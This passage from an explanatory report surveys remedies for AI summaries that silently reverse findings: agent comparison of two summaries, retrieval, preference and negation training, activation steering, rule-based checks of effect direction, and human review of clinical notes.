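The second remedy gives this prompt to two models and has an AI agent choose between their summaries. The agent must search the source at least four times to check points on which the summaries disagree. It prefers the summary that overstates less or, if they are similar in this, the one that covers more of the source. In early tests, letting the agent edit the summaries made them worse, so it must choose one unchanged.

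The agent's advantage over the prompt alone was not statistically significant. Compared with picking one of the two summaries at random, the agent lowered flips by 2.0 percentage points on filings, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 3.7 points on calls (interval 0.3 to 7.4).

The agent also improved the commercial forecasting product, whose forecasts then correlated 8.3% more strongly with actual returns than forecasts from the full documents did. In regular use, the product sends a summary to the agent when the summary leads to a different decision than the full document, and keeps the full document if the disagreement remains. This safeguard is sensible, but finding the disagreement requires processing the full document, which gives up part of the saving from summarizing.

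Comparing two summaries could also catch true reversals. Suppose two models each reverse 0.43% of findings, the rate of negation errors in GPT-4's notes, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 findings, they would disagree about the direction of roughly 86, which a person could then check. Both would reverse the same finding in about one case in 54,000. In practice, models share weaknesses. All the models tested on MedEvidence got certain questions wrong, and two models that have learned the same accepted view might both reverse a surprising result.

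Giving the model additional papers helped very little. Williams added ten related abstracts to the prompt for each trial, chosen partly with a database that links papers to the drugs and diseases they mention. The share of summary sentences that the entailment model rated as supported by the trial record rose by 1.3 percentage points. Retrieval mainly helps when a model lacks information, but a model that reverses a result usually has that result in its prompt. A related paper might also report the opposite finding and add to the confusion.

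### Training

Preference training may teach models to override documents, so Zahraei and colleagues tried using it to teach models to follow them. They took Tulu-3 8B from before its preference training and ran that stage with 1,119 pairs of answers in which the preferred one faithfully summarized a claim that models reject. The resulting model summarized rejected claims faithfully 86.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the standard version, and was no less faithful on accepted claims.

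Nearly all of the improvement was on sensitive topics, where the share rose from 55% to 85%. For false facts and wrong mathematics, which are closer to quantitative reports, it rose from about 82% to 83%, as inferred from the published figures. The results don't separate silent inversions from other unfaithful summaries. The researchers also did not test whether the new training made the model less capable or less safe.

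Gemma 3 27B's internal values differ consistently between documents it accepts and those it rejects. Shifting these values accordingly while the model was running raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% in a test of 100 cases, but the benefit disappeared when the shift was about twice the best size. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

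Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to respond more strongly to "not". A language model gives every possible next token a score. If *z* is the set of scores for a question and *z*ₙₒₜ is the set for its negated version, the training target is

*z* + β(*z*ₙₒₜ − *z*)

When β is 1, the target is the model's usual response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change that "not" causes. The method increases β until another answer beats the original one by a margin that depends on how confident the model was in the original.

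Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 4 when the question is about the capital of Spain. Adding "not" changes the scores to 7 and 6, so the model still answers "Madrid". If β is 1.8, the target scores are 4.6 for "Madrid" and 7.6 for "Paris". "Paris" now leads by 3, half the original lead of "Madrid".

The model was trained on one set of factual questions, and the improvement in the table was measured on five other benchmarks. Its average score on general tests fell slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7. Ordinary training on example answers made the model change its answer about as often, but the model then gave the same few answers to many different questions.

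The training may not help with summaries, which have to repeat the negated item instead of avoiding it. Before using the training for a summarizer, developers would need to check that the model keeps the "no" more often and doesn't start dropping the item.

### Computing the direction by rule

A simple program can work out the direction of a result if the source has a clearly labeled table. It needs no judgment from a language model:

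1. Read the two groups, the outcome, the estimate and the confidence interval from the table.
2. If the interval includes the no-difference value, record "no clear difference".
3. Otherwise, find the sign of the estimate and multiply it by the signs for the order of comparison and the outcome valence.
4. Compare the result with the direction in the summary.

Suppose the odds ratio for relapse with a drug versus placebo is 0.80, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.94. The program records that the drug reduced relapse, so it flags a summary stating that the drug increased it. If the interval ran from 0.60 to 1.07, the program would record "no clear difference" and flag any summary that claimed a benefit. It can catch reversals and null errors and count them separately.

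The same approach works for company accounts. A program can subtract one year's net income from the next and report whether a loss narrowed or widened, as long as it avoids calculating percentage changes from a negative starting value.

The last step is the hardest because summaries are free text. The model can label the direction of the effect in each sentence it writes, but the label may not match the sentence. It is safer to have the program choose the verb, such as "lowered" or "raised", and let the model write only the surrounding text. Someone still has to check that the model keeps the groups in the right order.

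A simpler safeguard is to print the estimate beside the claim, after a program has confirmed that the number matches the source. Readers can't tell the direction from the number alone, so its label has to include the outcome and the order of comparison, as in "odds ratio for relapse, drug versus placebo, 0.80".

Rules can also cause reversals. Someone has to record whether a high score on each scale is good or bad, and one wrong entry would reverse every finding that uses the scale. Such an error is consistent, which makes it easier to find and fix than the occasional reversals a language model may make.

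Rules work best when the data are structured, as in trial registries, the patient-record studies in RWESummary or a company's accounts. For a paper without usable tables, a model first has to extract the results, and it can swap the groups or attach a number to the wrong outcome. Rules are even harder to apply to medical conversations. A program could flag notes that omit a "no" or "not" from the transcript, but it would also flag correct rewording, such as "afebrile" for "no fever".

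No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how many reversals these checks catch in AI summaries, or how many correct summaries they flag.

### Human review

People can find reversals by carefully comparing a summary with its source, but it is unclear how often they do so in ordinary use. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors reviewed notes sentence by sentence after passing a test on the checking process. A busy doctor is unlikely to check a draft as thoroughly before signing it.

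Errors are also rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them. At the rate in that study, a doctor who reads 20 notes a day would see two or three negation errors in about 580 sentences. If the doctor caught 80% of them, the share of notes with a negation error would fall from about one in eight to one in 40. The 80% is an assumption, because no published study appears to have measured how many reversals doctors catch before signing AI-written notes.

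The doctor who held the consultation is probably the best person to review the note, ideally soon afterward, while they still remember the patient's answers. A later reader may notice that the plan contradicts the history but be unable to tell which is right. Readers of research summaries are usually in a similar position.

The doctors who labeled claims for Jung and colleagues found that checking every claim takes a long time. Reviewers could save time by first checking the statements where a reversal would matter most, such as those about allergies, stopped drugs and the main result of a trial.

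Software can also help by showing the relevant part of the source. Asgari and colleagues built a tool that highlights the transcript sentences most similar to the summary sentence under review. This should work well for many reversals, because a reversed sentence often shares most of its words with the original. It could fail when a patient answers a question with "no". The most similar sentence to "patient reports chest pain" may be the doctor's question, "Do you have any chest pain?", so the tool should also show the reply.
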